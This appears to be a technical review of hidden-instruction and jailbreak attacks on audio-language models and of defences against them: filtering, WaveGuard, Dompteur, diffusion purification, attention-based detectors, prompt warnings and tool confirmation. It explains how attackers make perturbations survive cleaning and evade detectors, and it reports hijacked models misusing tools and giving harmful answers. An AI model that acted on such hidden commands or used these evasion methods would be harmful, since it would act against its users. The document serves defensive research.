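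The study involved no human subjects, so it doesn't show whether listeners would notice the hidden instructions. Chen and colleagues published samples online, but that is no substitute for testing volunteers who don't know which recordings are altered. They also left psychoacoustic hiding out of their comparison, on the grounds that simple filtering had removed such perturbations in earlier work. A listening test like Qin and colleagues' would be straightforward to repeat, and should include people who have heard the original recording.

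AudioHijack's echoes occupy the same audible frequencies as the host audio, so some press accounts were wrong to call the attack ultrasonic. Qwen2-Audio, one of the models it hijacked, uses a Whisper encoder, whose input contains nothing above 8 kHz. The researchers also fed their files directly to the models, so there was no microphone to turn ultrasound into speech. A low-pass filter that removes only ultrasound would therefore leave the attack intact.

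### A weather question with a harmful answer

A louder perturbation can make the tampering obvious even if the words of the recording stay clear. In *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*, Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues (2026) altered a synthetic voice asking about the weather so that models responded with harmful material instead. Their method, WhisperInject, needs white-box access. It first searches for a harmful answer in the model's own style, using another language model to score each attempt for harmfulness. It then computes a perturbation that makes the model give that answer to the weather question. The attacker doesn't have to write a target answer for each topic, and an answer in the model's own phrasing should be easier to trigger.

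Dingeto and colleagues tested five models with harmful requests from two standard collections, 23 from AdvBench and all 100 from JailbreakBench. They report average success rates of 60% to 78%, but the rates depend heavily on which automatic judge was used to determine what counted as harmful. On JailbreakBench, the five-model average was 46% with one judge and 75% with another. For Phi-4-Multimodal alone, the rates were 34% and 73% with the same two judges.

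In the scenario that motivates the study, a viral video carries a hidden command that takes over smart devices near the viewer. The experiments were narrower because they used digital files with no loudspeaker, made the altered question the only request, and gave the models no tools to misuse. A harmful answer to an innocent question clearly shows that the method can steer a model, but Dingeto and colleagues did not show that it could control a device or override a separate request from a user.

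The perturbation could peak at a fifth of full scale, or −14 dBFS. Even if the voice also peaked at full scale, the perturbation would be only 14 dB below it, compared with an average of 31 dB in Carlini and Wagner's tests. Its amplitude relative to the voice would be about seven times as large as in those tests. STOI, a computed estimate of speech intelligibility where 1 means no loss, fell to 0.70. AudioHijack's speech scored 0.92, though against its reverberated reference.

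In the listening test, six people heard the altered recordings through headphones and answered one question, whether the audio sounded like "How's the weather today?" Every answer was yes, even when Dingeto and colleagues let the perturbation reach half of full scale. The words therefore remained clear. But people can easily recognise a short sentence through loud hiss, and nobody asked the participants whether they heard any, so the test does not show whether a listener would suspect tampering.

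### Noise played through a loudspeaker

The best evidence that perturbations can steer an audio-language model over the air comes from noise played on its own. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) used white-box access to compute short bursts of noise that made Qwen2-Audio write "Hey Qwen", a command to delete the user's calendar events, or a command to send money. The noise was the model's entire input, with no host recording. As digital files, the bursts worked in all 10 runs in each of 12 set-ups, including some where the noise peaked at only −40 dBFS.

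To test the attack in a room, they played noise peaking at −20 dBFS through an HP Chromebook's loudspeaker, recorded it on an iPhone 15 and gave the recording to the model. Noise computed for the digital file never worked when played this way, because the loudspeaker, air and microphone altered the fine detail it relied on.

Sadasivan and colleagues then computed noise designed to still work after random distortions. Allowing for shifts in time, with or without background noise, made no difference. Allowing for shifts and missing bands of frequencies raised the success rate to 70%, and allowing for all three raised it to 100%. Each figure comes from 10 runs of the model with different random seeds, apparently on the same recording, so the figures measure how consistently the model responded and give little evidence of how the attack would do in other rooms or with other phones.

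The model also had no tool for sending money, so it only wrote out a command to do so. The researchers describe this as a basic scenario without real wake-word detection or password checks. A product might not treat a command in the model's own output as a request from the user.

They call the noise stealthy but report no listening test, distance or playback volume. With no host recording to mask it, a four-second burst would probably be audible to anyone nearby. It might pass for static or a faulty loudspeaker, and a bystander could not tell that it carried a command.

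Sadasivan and colleagues also added noise to other people's speech, but only to disrupt transcription. In a digital test, they added noise to 2,000 clips of read speech and compared the model's transcripts with those it produced from the clean audio. When the noise peaked at −20 dBFS, the word error rate was 55% for computed noise and 21% for random noise of similar strength. At −40 dBFS, the rates were closer, at 28% for computed noise and 21% for random noise. Computed noise also disrupted transcription more than random noise when played over the air, in a test using 25 clips.

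These results don't show that hidden audio from a loudspeaker can steer an audio-language model while a user is speaking. The recordings that steered such models under many different user requests were digital files, and the noise that steered one through a real loudspeaker was played with no user speaking. Li and colleagues' VRIFLE attack did steer a speech recogniser during live speech, but it used ultrasound and changed only the transcript. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of models that combine three kinds of input, reports that perturbations to the audio alone still worked after simulated room echo. But they transferred poorly between models, so an attacker would need to know which model the target uses.

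## Do filtering, compression and resampling remove instructions hidden in audible sound?

A perturbation hidden in speech or music occupies the same frequencies at the same moments as the speech or music, so a frequency cut-off can't separate them as it can with infrasound or ultrasound. Cleaning has to rely on the perturbation usually being much fainter than the surrounding sound and dependent on fine detail. Several ordinary operations destroy that detail, and they often break a perturbation that wasn't designed to survive them. An attacker who expects these operations can usually get past them by making the perturbation louder, and the simplest filters require only a tiny increase.

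### What each operation discards

Band-limiting removes frequencies outside a chosen range, such as 200 to 7,000 Hz, and leaves the rest unchanged. Resampling down and back up removes more of the sound. In *WaveGuard*, a study of defences for speech recognisers, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) reduced recordings from 16,000 samples a second to 6,000, then filled in the missing samples by interpolation. This restores the number of samples but not the detail above 3 kHz.

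MP3, AAC and similar formats discard much of the sound that the host audio masks. This can include a masked perturbation, so several studies listed in *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022) proposed MP3 compression as a defence. However, the compressed audio only has to sound right, and at high bit rates these formats keep a good deal of sound that nobody can hear.

Linear predictive coding (LPC) rebuilds speech from a simple model of the voice. It predicts each sample *x*(*n*) from the *p* samples before it:

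*x*(*n*) = *a*₁*x*(*n* − 1) + *a*₂*x*(*n* − 2) + … + *aₚx*(*n* − *p*) + *e*(*n*).

The coefficients *a* describe how the mouth and throat shape the sound, and the remainder *e*(*n*) represents the buzz or hiss being shaped. Hussain and colleagues kept 20 coefficients for each 25-millisecond window and replaced the remainder with random noise. A perturbation gets through only if it changes the coefficients. Losing the rest makes the voice sound more like a whisper and would degrade music even more, which matters for a model that also answers questions about music.

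Hussain and colleagues also converted recordings into an 80-channel mel spectrogram, similar to Whisper's, and then estimated a waveform from it. This "mel inversion" discards the phase (the exact timing of each frequency's cycles) and the differences between neighbouring frequencies that share a channel.

Coarser quantisation rounds every sample to one of fewer levels. A 16-bit file has 65,536 levels and a 6-bit version has 64, so the 6-bit levels are 1,024 of the original steps apart. If an attacker adds 80 steps to a sample, the change is much smaller than the gap between levels.

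| Original sample | Rounded | With 80 added | Rounded | Change that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,120 | 5,080 | 5,120 | 0 |
| 4,590 | 4,096 | 4,670 | 5,120 | 1,024 |

The rounding erases the first change and makes the second one 13 times as large. If the samples are spread evenly between levels, adding 80 pushes about 8% of them over a boundary. Each of those moves by 1,024, so the average change is still 80. The perturbation is still present among rounding errors of up to 512 per sample, and a model that combines thousands of samples may pick up some of it. In quiet passages, where the speech stays within 512 of zero, everything rounds to zero, including the user's soft consonants.

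### Comparing the output before and after

WaveGuard uses these distortions to detect attacks, so they don't have to restore the recording. It transcribes the audio before and after a distortion, and flags the audio if the two transcripts differ by more than a set share of their characters. A mild distortion should disrupt a finely tuned perturbation without much changing the transcript of ordinary speech. In one example, a recogniser transcribed an attacked recording as "browse to evil dot com", but after mel inversion it produced the original sentence with one letter missing.

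Hussain and colleagues tested five distortions on 100 recordings and four attacks, including Carlini and Wagner's method and both of Qin's (the masked one and the one built to survive room echo). They scored the detector by AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked recording gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The results ranged from 0.91 to 1.00. The distortions took 0.001 to 0.8 seconds per recording, compared with 2.5 seconds for one of the recognisers, though the system also has to run the recogniser twice.

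These were good results for 2021, on recognisers that are now obsolete and against attackers who didn't know about the detector.

Chen and colleagues later tried four of the distortions (quantisation, resampling, filtering and LPC) on AudioHijack, whose perturbation takes the form of room echo. All four gave an AUC below 0.6, barely better than guessing.

They had to change the method, because an audio-language model's answer is not a transcript and its wording can vary. Instead of characters, they compared the probabilities that the model gave its possible outputs before and after the distortion. If *P* and *Q* are the two sets of probabilities, the score is

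KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) + KL(*Q* ‖ *P*), where KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *p* log(*p* / *q*).

It is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

Chen and colleagues suggest that detection may have failed because the distortions don't remove the echo, or because the score is too unstable to use. If the echo survives, the distortions also fail to clean the audio. But if the problem is that clean recordings shift as much as attacked ones, a distorted recording might no longer hijack the model, even though the score can't detect the attack. The study doesn't report how often the attack still worked after each distortion, so its results don't show which explanation is right. It also didn't test mel inversion, the distortion that Hussain and colleagues recommended for products.

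The echo itself may survive, because reverberation changes the strength of whole frequency bands over tens of milliseconds, and LPC and coarse spectrograms are designed to preserve such changes. Added noise relies more on individual samples, which those operations scramble.

### Token masking and false alarms

Chen and colleagues did better by hiding some of the audio tokens from the model and measuring how much its output probabilities changed. The AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.85 and was higher when they hid fewer tokens.

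The number of alarms an operator should expect depends on the detection threshold, which an AUC doesn't specify. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean recordings. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of attacks missed equals the share of clean recordings flagged. For token masking it was between 0.21 and 0.36, so even the best result at that threshold was 21% of attacks missed and 21% of clean recordings flagged.

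In a laboratory test with equal numbers of each, that looks tolerable. Nobody knows how common hidden instructions are in real uploads, but suppose they are in one recording in 10,000. Among a million recordings, the best setting would give these results:

| | Recordings | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 79 | 21 |
| Clean | 999,900 | 209,979 | 789,921 |

Only 79 of 210,058 alarms are true, or about 0.04%. For half the alarms to be true, the detector would have to catch the same share of malicious recordings while flagging only about one clean recording in 12,700. Even if one recording in 100 were malicious, fewer than 4% of alarms would be true. A product that blocked every flagged file would be unusable, because it would reject a fifth of its users' recordings.

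### Removing what people cannot hear

Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, started from the view that perturbations will always exist and tried to force them to be audible. Their filter computes a hearing threshold for every cell of a recording's spectrogram, taking into account both the ear's limits and masking by other sounds. It sets a cell to zero if

*S* ≤ *H* + *Φ*,

where *S* is the level in the cell, *H* is the hearing threshold and *Φ* is a safety margin in decibels. At *Φ* = 0 the filter removes only what the model of hearing classifies as inaudible. A larger margin also removes faint audible sound. A band-pass filter then discards everything outside 200 to 7,000 Hz.

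They trained the recogniser, Kaldi, from scratch on filtered speech, rather than only putting this filter in front of an existing recogniser. The word error rates on clean test recordings explain this choice.

| Recogniser | Ordinary recordings | Recordings with inaudible parts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Kaldi | 5.90% | 8.74% |
| Kaldi retrained on filtered speech | 6.33% | 6.10% |

Removing sound that people supposedly can't hear caused the unmodified recogniser to make almost 50% more errors, so it must have been using that sound. Retraining eliminated nearly all of the extra errors.

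Eisenhofer and colleagues then attacked the retrained system with full knowledge of the filter. They tried to make it transcribe 50 speech recordings, each about five seconds long, as "send secret financial report". They measured the noise with segmental signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which averages the ratio over 16-millisecond pieces.

| System attacked | Attacks that worked | Average SNR of those attacks |
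|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Kaldi, masked perturbation | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Retrained, *Φ* = 0 | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Retrained, *Φ* = 6 | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Retrained, *Φ* = 12 | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Retrained, *Φ* = 14 | 0 of 50 | – |

A negative SNR means that the perturbation carried more power than the speech. The study's main result, that the defence forces attackers to add 24 dB more noise, comes from the *Φ* = 12 setting, where only two attacks worked. With the ordinary hearing threshold, every attack worked and the noise rose by about 5 dB. The harshest setting stopped all 50 attacks but raised the word error rate on clean speech to 7.83%, a noticeable loss that a cautious operator might accept.

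All 50 attacks hidden in music worked at *Φ* = 0, with an average SNR of 26 dB. Eisenhofer and colleagues attribute the high ratio to music's wide range of loudness and say the added noise was about as strong as in speech.

They also ran a listening test in which 355 people rated the quality of clean and attacked recordings of speech, music and birdsong. Listeners rated the recordings made to beat Dompteur clearly worse than those made to beat unmodified Kaldi. The test shows that the noise was audible to listeners who had a clean reference for comparison. It is weaker evidence that a user would notice the noise in a single tampered file they had no reason to suspect.

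### Does simple filtering remove a masked perturbation?

Chen and colleagues cited Dompteur when they dismissed masked perturbations as easy to filter out, but it supports a narrower claim. The original masking attack produced no working recordings against the retrained system, as expected, since the filter deletes the cells the attack uses. But the defence was more than simple filtering, because the filter recalculates its threshold for every frame and the recogniser behind it had been retrained. The main tests did not include an attack on an unmodified recogniser with only the filter in front of it. Once the attacker took the filter into account, all 50 attacks worked at the ordinary threshold.

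Band-pass filtering did little to stop the attacks. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested it without psychoacoustic filtering, attacking speech recognisers trained on different frequency bands. All 20 attacks worked when the recogniser kept 500 to 7,000 Hz, and 11 of 20 still worked when it kept only 300 to 3,000 Hz, roughly the range of a telephone line. The perturbations were about equally strong in every band because the attacker moved them into whatever range remained.

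WaveGuard supports the claim better. Of the attacks Hussain and colleagues tested, Qin's masked perturbation was the easiest to undo. In the example they print, four of the five distortions restored the original sentence exactly, and plain filtering got it nearly right. So simple processing can remove a masked perturbation if the attacker hasn't prepared for it, but that isn't enough to treat masking as a solved problem.

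### Attackers who expect the cleaning

An ordinary search makes the chosen response likely for the altered recording, *x* + *δ*, before any processing. An adaptive attacker instead makes it likely on average across the operations that the product might apply. If *g* is one such operation, the attacker replaces the loss for *x* + *δ* with the average loss for *g*(*x* + *δ*) over all the expected operations. For steps that change abruptly, such as rounding, the attacker uses a smooth approximation during the search, as AudioHijack did for discrete tokens.

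A perturbation found in this way can rely only on features that the operations keep, which tend to be the ones that matter for hearing speech, so it has to be louder. Hussain and colleagues measured how much louder by attacking their own detector until it did no better than guessing.

| Distortion the attacker had to beat | Peak of the perturbation relative to the speech | Increase over no defence | Detector's AUC |
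|---|---|---|---|
| None | −45.3 dB | – | – |
| Filtering | −44.1 dB | 1.2 dB | 0.45 |
| 6-bit quantisation | −36.7 dB | 8.6 dB | 0.11 |
| Resampling down and up | −32.7 dB | 12.6 dB | 0.31 |
| LPC | −16.7 dB | 28.6 dB | 0.21 |
| Mel inversion | −15.1 dB | 30.2 dB | 0.48 |

An AUC below 0.5 means that the attacked recordings changed less under the distortion than clean ones did. To evade filtering, the attacker had to make the perturbation only about 1 dB louder, which no one would notice. The perturbation needed to evade resampling was still slightly quieter than the average in Carlini and Wagner's original tests. LPC and mel inversion were much harder to evade. Both detectors still had an AUC above 0.9 when the perturbation peaked 29 dB below the speech, and the attacker defeated them only with noise at about a sixth of the speech's amplitude.

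LPC may be a stronger defence than these figures suggest. The attacker knew the exact random noise that would replace the remainder *e*(*n*), because Hussain and colleagues fixed it in advance. If a product drew fresh noise each time, the attacker would have to find a perturbation that works for many draws. Choosing among several distortions at random also makes the attack harder, but not impossible, since the attacker can average over all of them when searching for a perturbation. This can work on an audio-language model. Sadasivan's noise bursts survived a real loudspeaker and microphone, though only after a search over several random distortions.

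The increases in the table were all measured for added noise against one old recogniser. AudioHijack's echo might still pass for a more reverberant room if it grew by 10 dB, though a 30 dB increase would be obvious. Listeners may therefore be less suspicious of a louder echo than of hiss that grew by the same amount. Chen and colleagues did not test an AudioHijack recording built to survive cleaning.

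They did test an adaptive attacker against a different detector, which measures how much attention the model gives the recording compared with the user's request. The detector caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. When the attacker adapted the attack to draw less attention to the recording, the detector caught 69%, and the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points. Avoiding detection more often made the attack slightly less reliable, rather than slightly louder as in the earlier case.

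### Regenerating the recording

Diffusion purification tries to avoid this contest by replacing the recording with a new one. A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to turn noise into realistic sound by removing the noise in small steps. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) introduced a version called AudioPure, which first adds a little random noise to drown the perturbation and then has the network remove it. The mixture after the first stage is

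*xₜ* = √*α* × *x* + √(1 − *α*) × noise,

where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and a smaller value means more noise. Take a perturbation 31 dB below the voice and add noise 20 dB below the voice. The noise is now 11 dB stronger than the perturbation, and the network, which learned from clean speech, fills in what clean speech would probably have contained.

*Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification for Speaker Verification* (2023) relies on a mathematical result that adding noise makes clean and attacked recordings steadily harder to tell apart statistically. But the noise also drowns out soft consonants. The more noise the defender adds, the more speech the network has to fill in, and it can fill in a wrong word that sounds clear and natural. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes later attempts to ease this trade-off. One sets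 the amount of noise separately for each recording. Another adds no noise, which gives better sound but takes longer and needs a large collection of attacked recordings for training.

These methods protect classifiers and speaker-identification systems, which output only a label or a yes or no. A voice assistant needs every word of a long recording, and often the background sounds too. Echo attacks are also difficult to remove because the network restores whatever resembles natural sound, which includes reverberation if it was trained on recordings made in ordinary rooms. It might reduce the echo without removing what makes the attack work. A network trained to remove reverberation seems a more promising defence against AudioHijack, though Chen and colleagues did not try one.

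### Denoising on audio-language models

Most current work on denoising for audio-language models is meant to help them handle noisy surroundings. *Long-Term Memory-Guided Enhancement for Target Perception in Audio-Language Models* (2026) reviews many of these methods and describes their purpose as handling noise, interfering sounds and realistic scenes. This work does at least show how much cleaning the audio harms performance when there is no attack.

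*Focus Then Listen* (Yin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents an enhancer that works with existing models without retraining them. It separates a recording into speech and other sounds. A language model then determines from the user's request whether the task needs the speech, the other sounds or both, and the enhancer strengthens what is needed. The table gives word error rates with and without the enhancer.

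| Model | Clean speech | Speech 10 dB weaker than other sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 2.18% → 2.17% | 27.45% → 25.39% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 2.61% → 2.61% | 31.67% → 28.41% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 2.16% → 2.23% | 20.42% → 18.61% |

The enhancer did almost no harm to clean speech and helped modestly in heavy noise. On clean recordings of other sounds, Qwen3-Omni's accuracy at answering questions fell from 43.1% to 41.5%, a difference of two questions out of 130. The choice of separator also affected how well Audio Flamingo 3 transcribed speech. One separator that generates its output, and so can add sounds that were never in the recording, often made transcription worse. Another, designed for speech enhancement, led to fewer errors than Yin and colleagues' own separator, even though theirs separated the sounds slightly more cleanly. They suggest that overly aggressive separation can remove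 cues the model needs.

They did not test any attacks, and the enhancer's design suggests that it would stop few of them. For speech tasks, it mixes the separated speech in equal parts with the original recording to protect the model from artefacts. Even if the separation removed a perturbation completely, the mix would still contain it at half its amplitude, only 6 dB weaker. When the task needs both speech and non-speech sounds, the enhancer passes the recording through unaltered. They tried two language models for choosing between these options, and the smaller one chose the unaltered recording for every question about non-speech sounds.

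The separator was also trained on mixtures in which speech and other sounds were within 10 dB of each other. AudioHijack's perturbation is much fainter relative to its host and consists of echoes of that host, so a separator would probably classify it as speech.

Two studies tested cleaning the audio as a defence against jailbreaks of audio-language models. *SPIRIT* (2025) reports that on Qwen2-Audio, adding random noise and running a denoising algorithm both did notably worse than altering a small share of the values inside the model. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) tried AAC and MP3 compression among other defences and concluded that audio jailbreaks need better ones. Cleaning has attracted little attention even in research on audio jailbreaks. The first version of *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a jailbreak benchmark covering 12 models, included five defences, which all worked on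 the prompt or the response and left the audio unchanged.

Hidden instructions must be louder to survive filtering, compression or resampling. This should be a bigger problem for someone who tampers with another person's meeting recording than for a jailbreaker, because the meeting recording has to sound normal. To find out how much bigger, researchers would have to rebuild AudioHijack's recordings to survive each operation, measure how often they still hijack the model, and play them to people who don't know which files are altered.

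## What protects a voice system when a hidden command survives the cleaning?

If a hidden command survives filtering and compression, the remaining safeguards are in the model and in the software that acts on its output. How many hidden commands reach them depends on how the product processes its input audio, which vendors only partly document.

### What vendors document about audio input

Developers who use OpenAI's Realtime API send sound at 24,000 samples a second or in one of two telephone formats. OpenAI offers four groups of input settings: format, noise reduction, transcription and turn detection, which works out when the user starts and finishes speaking. None of them sets a target volume or a cut-off frequency. Noise reduction runs before the sound reaches the speech detector and the model, but it is off by default, according to OpenAI's *Server events* documentation.

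Google's Live API lets apps hold spoken conversations with Gemini models. Google's developer guide, *Capabilities of the Live API*, specifies the input format but doesn't mention noise reduction, gain control or filtering. Speech detection is on by default, according to Google's documentation for its Agent Development Kit. Microsoft's *Voice live API reference* lists noise reduction and echo cancellation among the built-in features.

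| Interface | Audio format | Noise reduction | Speech detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Realtime API | 24,000 samples a second, or telephone formats | Optional, off by default | By volume, or by a model that estimates whether the user has finished |
| Google Live API | 16-bit, 16,000 samples a second | Not mentioned in the guide | Automatic by default |
| Microsoft Voice Live API | 16-bit at various rates, or telephone formats | Built in | Several methods |

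Vendors may filter audio on their servers without documenting it, so these gaps don't prove that infrasound reaches the models. But developers can't rely on an undocumented filter. They would do better to apply their own high-pass filter before sending the audio.

The sample rates limit OpenAI's input to frequencies below 12 kHz and Google's to those below 8 kHz. A detector that looks for leftover near-ultrasound therefore has to run on the user's device, before the audio is converted to these rates. The 20 kHz test tone works at either rate, because careless resampling shifts it to 4 kHz in both cases.

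Speech detection is meant to decide when the model should reply, not to provide security. OpenAI's simpler method responds to volume, and developers can raise its threshold. A faint command in a silent stream might never cross that threshold. Once the user is talking, the same command could get through with her speech, even during a short pause, because the detector by default waits for half a second of silence before it ends her turn. When a turn ends, the API responds automatically unless the developer switches this off. An ultrasonic command that leaves a strong copy in the speech band could therefore start an exchange while nobody in the room is speaking.

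Browsers usually apply echo cancellation, noise suppression and automatic gain control to microphone input, but a web application can ask for all three to be turned off. Uploaded files skip this processing, and they have been the more successful route for steering audio-language models.

Some audio never passes through the developer's software. In an example from Google's guide to audio input, the program gives Gemini the address of a YouTube video and asks for a transcript. The developer can't filter sound that goes straight from one Google service to another, so Google would have to do any cleaning.

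Developers have struggled to find out what Google does with audio files. On its developer forum, *Gemini downsamples audio files to a 16 Kbps bitrate?* and a post by woodstick in *About gemini audio input* both cite documentation that Gemini reduces audio to "16 Kbps". A reply to woodstick confirmed that Gemini merges multiple channels into one, but its writer was unsure about the sample rate and bit depth. Uncompressed 16-bit audio sampled at 16 kHz takes 256 kilobits a second, so a true 16 Kbps would mean compressing it to a sixteenth of its size, which might destroy a delicate perturbation. If the documentation meant 16 kHz, Gemini removes only frequencies above 8 kHz, and a perturbation in the speech band would be unaffected.

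### Warning the model

Chen and colleagues also tried to stop AudioHijack without cleaning the sound. In one test, they added a warning to Voxtral-Mini's prompt that altered audio can contain hidden instructions, along with two examples. One showed a normal exchange, and the other showed an assistant agreeing to delete all of a user's emails when she had asked for a transcript.

The warning lowered the attack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour, but by more for refusals and phishing links. Chen and colleagues had prepared the recordings without the warning, so the drop would probably be even smaller if an attacker included similar warnings in the search for a perturbation.

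The weak result makes sense because a warning helps only if the model can recognise an instruction in the recording, and AudioHijack's recordings don't have to contain one. The attack also worked across many user requests, and a warning is another change to the text around the recording.

A spoken command should be easier for a model to recognise and ignore, but the experiments with audible speech gave mixed results. Hou and colleagues' protective prompt helped SALMONN considerably and GPT-4o-audio-preview hardly at all. It instructed the models to resolve competing instructions by following whichever seemed "most coherent and contextually relevant". That criterion doesn't identify which instruction is the user's, and an attacker can write one that is both coherent and relevant.

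Hou and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for added everyday sounds. It told the model to ignore toilet flushes, sea waves and crickets. With this prompt, the share of attacks that failed rose only from 26% to 28% on GPT-4o-audio-preview and fell from 32% to 30% on Qwen-omni-turbo. A developer would not know in advance which sounds to list.

### Asking the model to check its answer

Another defence is to have the model check its own response. Chen and colleagues gave the model the user's request and its own answer, and asked whether the answer reflected the request or some unintended command. This check caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal answers.

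The check missed nearly all the attacks in which the model claimed it could not hear the recording or refused to help. Those answers look like ordinary failures, and a refusal is still a response to the request. The check worked better when the answer was openly malicious.

A separate text model could do the checking without receiving the recording. The perturbation couldn't affect the checker directly, but the attacker's words would still reach it in the answer. If the user spoke her request instead of typing it, the checker would also need a reliable transcript of it. Chen and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

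Checking delays the assistant's reply, which is awkward in live conversation. A product could limit the delay by checking only when the model tries to use a tool. If the user asked for a summary, an attempt to send an email is also easier to spot than a false sentence in the summary, because it clearly doesn't match the request.

### Reading the model's attention

The most successful detector in the study used the model's attention weights. Each layer of a language model has many attention heads, and each head assigns its own weights to the parts of the input. For each head, Chen and colleagues subtracted the weight on the user's request from the weight on the recording. They reduced these differences to a few dimensions and trained a simple classifier on them to separate attacked recordings from clean ones.

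When an attacker reduced the attention drawn to the recording, the classifier's recall (the share of attacks it caught) fell from 0.93 to 0.69, and its precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) fell from 0.98 to 0.90.

The fall in precision suggests that the researchers retrained the classifier for this attacker. Changing the attack doesn't change the clean recordings, so the original classifier would have raised the same number of false alarms. With 69% of attacks caught instead of 93%, its precision would have been about 0.97. If they did retrain it, the recall of 0.69 is for a detector trained on examples of the new attack, and one trained only on the old attack might do worse.

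The attacker in this test also used a fairly simple method that aimed to reduce overall attention but didn't search for recordings the classifier would accept. A more determined attacker could include the classifier in the search, as Hussain and colleagues did with WaveGuard.

Even the original detector flagged about 2% of clean recordings, assuming the test contained equal numbers of clean and attacked ones. If one recording in 10,000 contained an attack, that rate would produce about 200 false alarms for each attack caught. A product might tolerate this if an alarm only switched off the model's tools for that recording, since most users who wanted a summary would lose nothing.

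Developers who use a model through a commercial API normally can't read its attention weights, so the vendor would have to run this detector for them.

### Other changes to the model

More randomness in the output weakens the attack somewhat. A setting called temperature controls how readily a language model picks less probable tokens. When Chen and colleagues raised it on Voxtral-Mini, the attack succeeded less often. Success fell fastest for tool misuse, because software accepts a tool request only in an exact format. But the attack still worked in more than 60% of trials at a temperature of 1.3, almost double the default of 0.7. The same randomness would presumably also spoil some legitimate tool requests.

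*SPIRIT* reported that altering values inside the model protected against jailbreaks better than cleaning the audio did. It is unclear whether this would also work against hidden instructions. In a jailbreak test, the defence succeeds if the model refuses a harmful request. But an injected instruction may be to do something ordinary, such as sending an email, which the model should do when the user wants it, so a defence against injection has to determine who gave the instruction.

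### Confirmation before an action

Since none of these defences reliably keeps the model from being hijacked, a product also needs to limit what a hijacked model can do. Asking the user for confirmation can help. In Chen and colleagues' test of a two-step calendar attack, Voxtral-Mini wrote the attacker's chosen text in 89% of trials but completed both steps in only 59%, because it often stopped to ask first.

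The model tended to ask this question, but no rule required it to, and the tendency was unreliable. In the single-step attacks, which made the model search the web or download a file, Voxtral-Mini carried out the attacker's action in 89% to 96% of trials. An attacker could also look for a perturbation that makes the model skip the question.

Software can require the user's confirmation before a tool runs, regardless of what the model writes. The model's request to use a tool is only text until a program carries it out, so that program can wait for the user's answer first. OpenAI's Realtime API does this by default for tools on remote servers reached through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside services. Developers can turn approval off for some or all of these tools. The API's ordinary function tools have no approval setting because the developer's own program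 runs them, so the developer has to add a confirmation step.

The confirmation should show the actual recipient and contents, taken from the tool request rather than from the model's own description, which might be false if the model has been hijacked. A tap on a screen is also safer than a spoken "yes", which an attacker's hidden loudspeaker could play.

Users will probably notice a strange confirmation request if they didn't ask for any action. Someone who wanted a meeting summary has no reason to approve an email containing her calendar. But if she asked the assistant to email the summary to her team, she expects a confirmation request and may not notice an extra address in it. People who see these requests many times a day also tend to approve them without reading.

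Without confirmation, a user may not know that anything has happened. Google's *Live API capabilities guide* describes a setting on some models that lets a conversation continue while a tool runs, with an option to handle the tool's result silently. This is useful for background tasks but would also make an unwanted one harder to notice.

### Fewer tools, and recordings as data

Most tasks that involve an uploaded recording need no tools. A developer can set OpenAI's API so that the model can't call any tool and must answer with a message. If a product used this setting whenever it summarised a recording, the model couldn't follow a hidden instruction to send an email and would, at worst, write a sentence about sending one.

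When a task does need tools, the developer can allow only certain ones. OpenAI's settings can restrict a remote server to a named list of tools or to those marked read-only, meaning they don't change data. The read-only label comes from the server that offers the tool, so it is only as trustworthy as that server. A read-only tool can also leak information. For example, a hijacked model could put private details into the search terms of a web search.

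Limits on a tool's inputs can close some of these gaps. An email tool that accepts only addresses from the user's contacts would have blocked the calendar attack, whatever Voxtral-Mini wrote. A download tool could accept files only from approved sites. These checks don't rely on detecting the hidden command, so a better perturbation won't defeat them, but the email check would also block legitimate messages to people who aren't in the user's contacts.

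Developers sometimes try to make a model treat a recording as data, either by telling it that the recording's contents are not instructions or by keeping the user's request in a separate text field. This doesn't stop AudioHijack. Many of the test requests were typed, with the recording supplied separately, and the attack worked about as well on them as on spoken requests.

A firmer separation uses two models. The first processes the recording and has no tools, while the second has tools but receives only the first model's text. The perturbation can't act on the second model because no sound reaches it. However, the first model might include the attacker's instruction in its summary, so the second must treat the summary as untrusted. This turns the audio problem into ordinary prompt injection, in text that developers can inspect.

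### Checking who is speaking

Speaker verification compares a voice with a stored sample from the authorised user. It could block a quiet or ultrasonic command in a stranger's voice if the system checks every command and not just the wake word. An attacker can get around this by cloning the user's voice. The system can also reject the real user when they have a cold or the room is noisy.

Checking the speaker's voice offers little protection against a tampered recording. A meeting normally contains many people's voices, so an unfamiliar one is not suspicious. The request to summarise the meeting comes from the authorised user and passes the check. AudioHijack adds no new speaker to the recording, only altered echoes of the sound already there. An attack like VRIFLE, which changes how a recogniser transcribes the user's live speech, could also pass because the user is still the one speaking.

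### Showing a transcript

A visible transcript can reveal a spoken command that the user didn't hear. If the recogniser transcribes an ultrasonic command or a whisper amplified by normalisation, the user may notice a sentence that nobody in the room said. This protects her only if the product shows the sentence before acting on it.

Products don't always have a transcript to show. OpenAI's Realtime API doesn't transcribe the user's speech by default, and when a developer turns transcription on, it may finish after the model has responded. For uploaded audio, Google's guide tells developers to request a transcript in the prompt.

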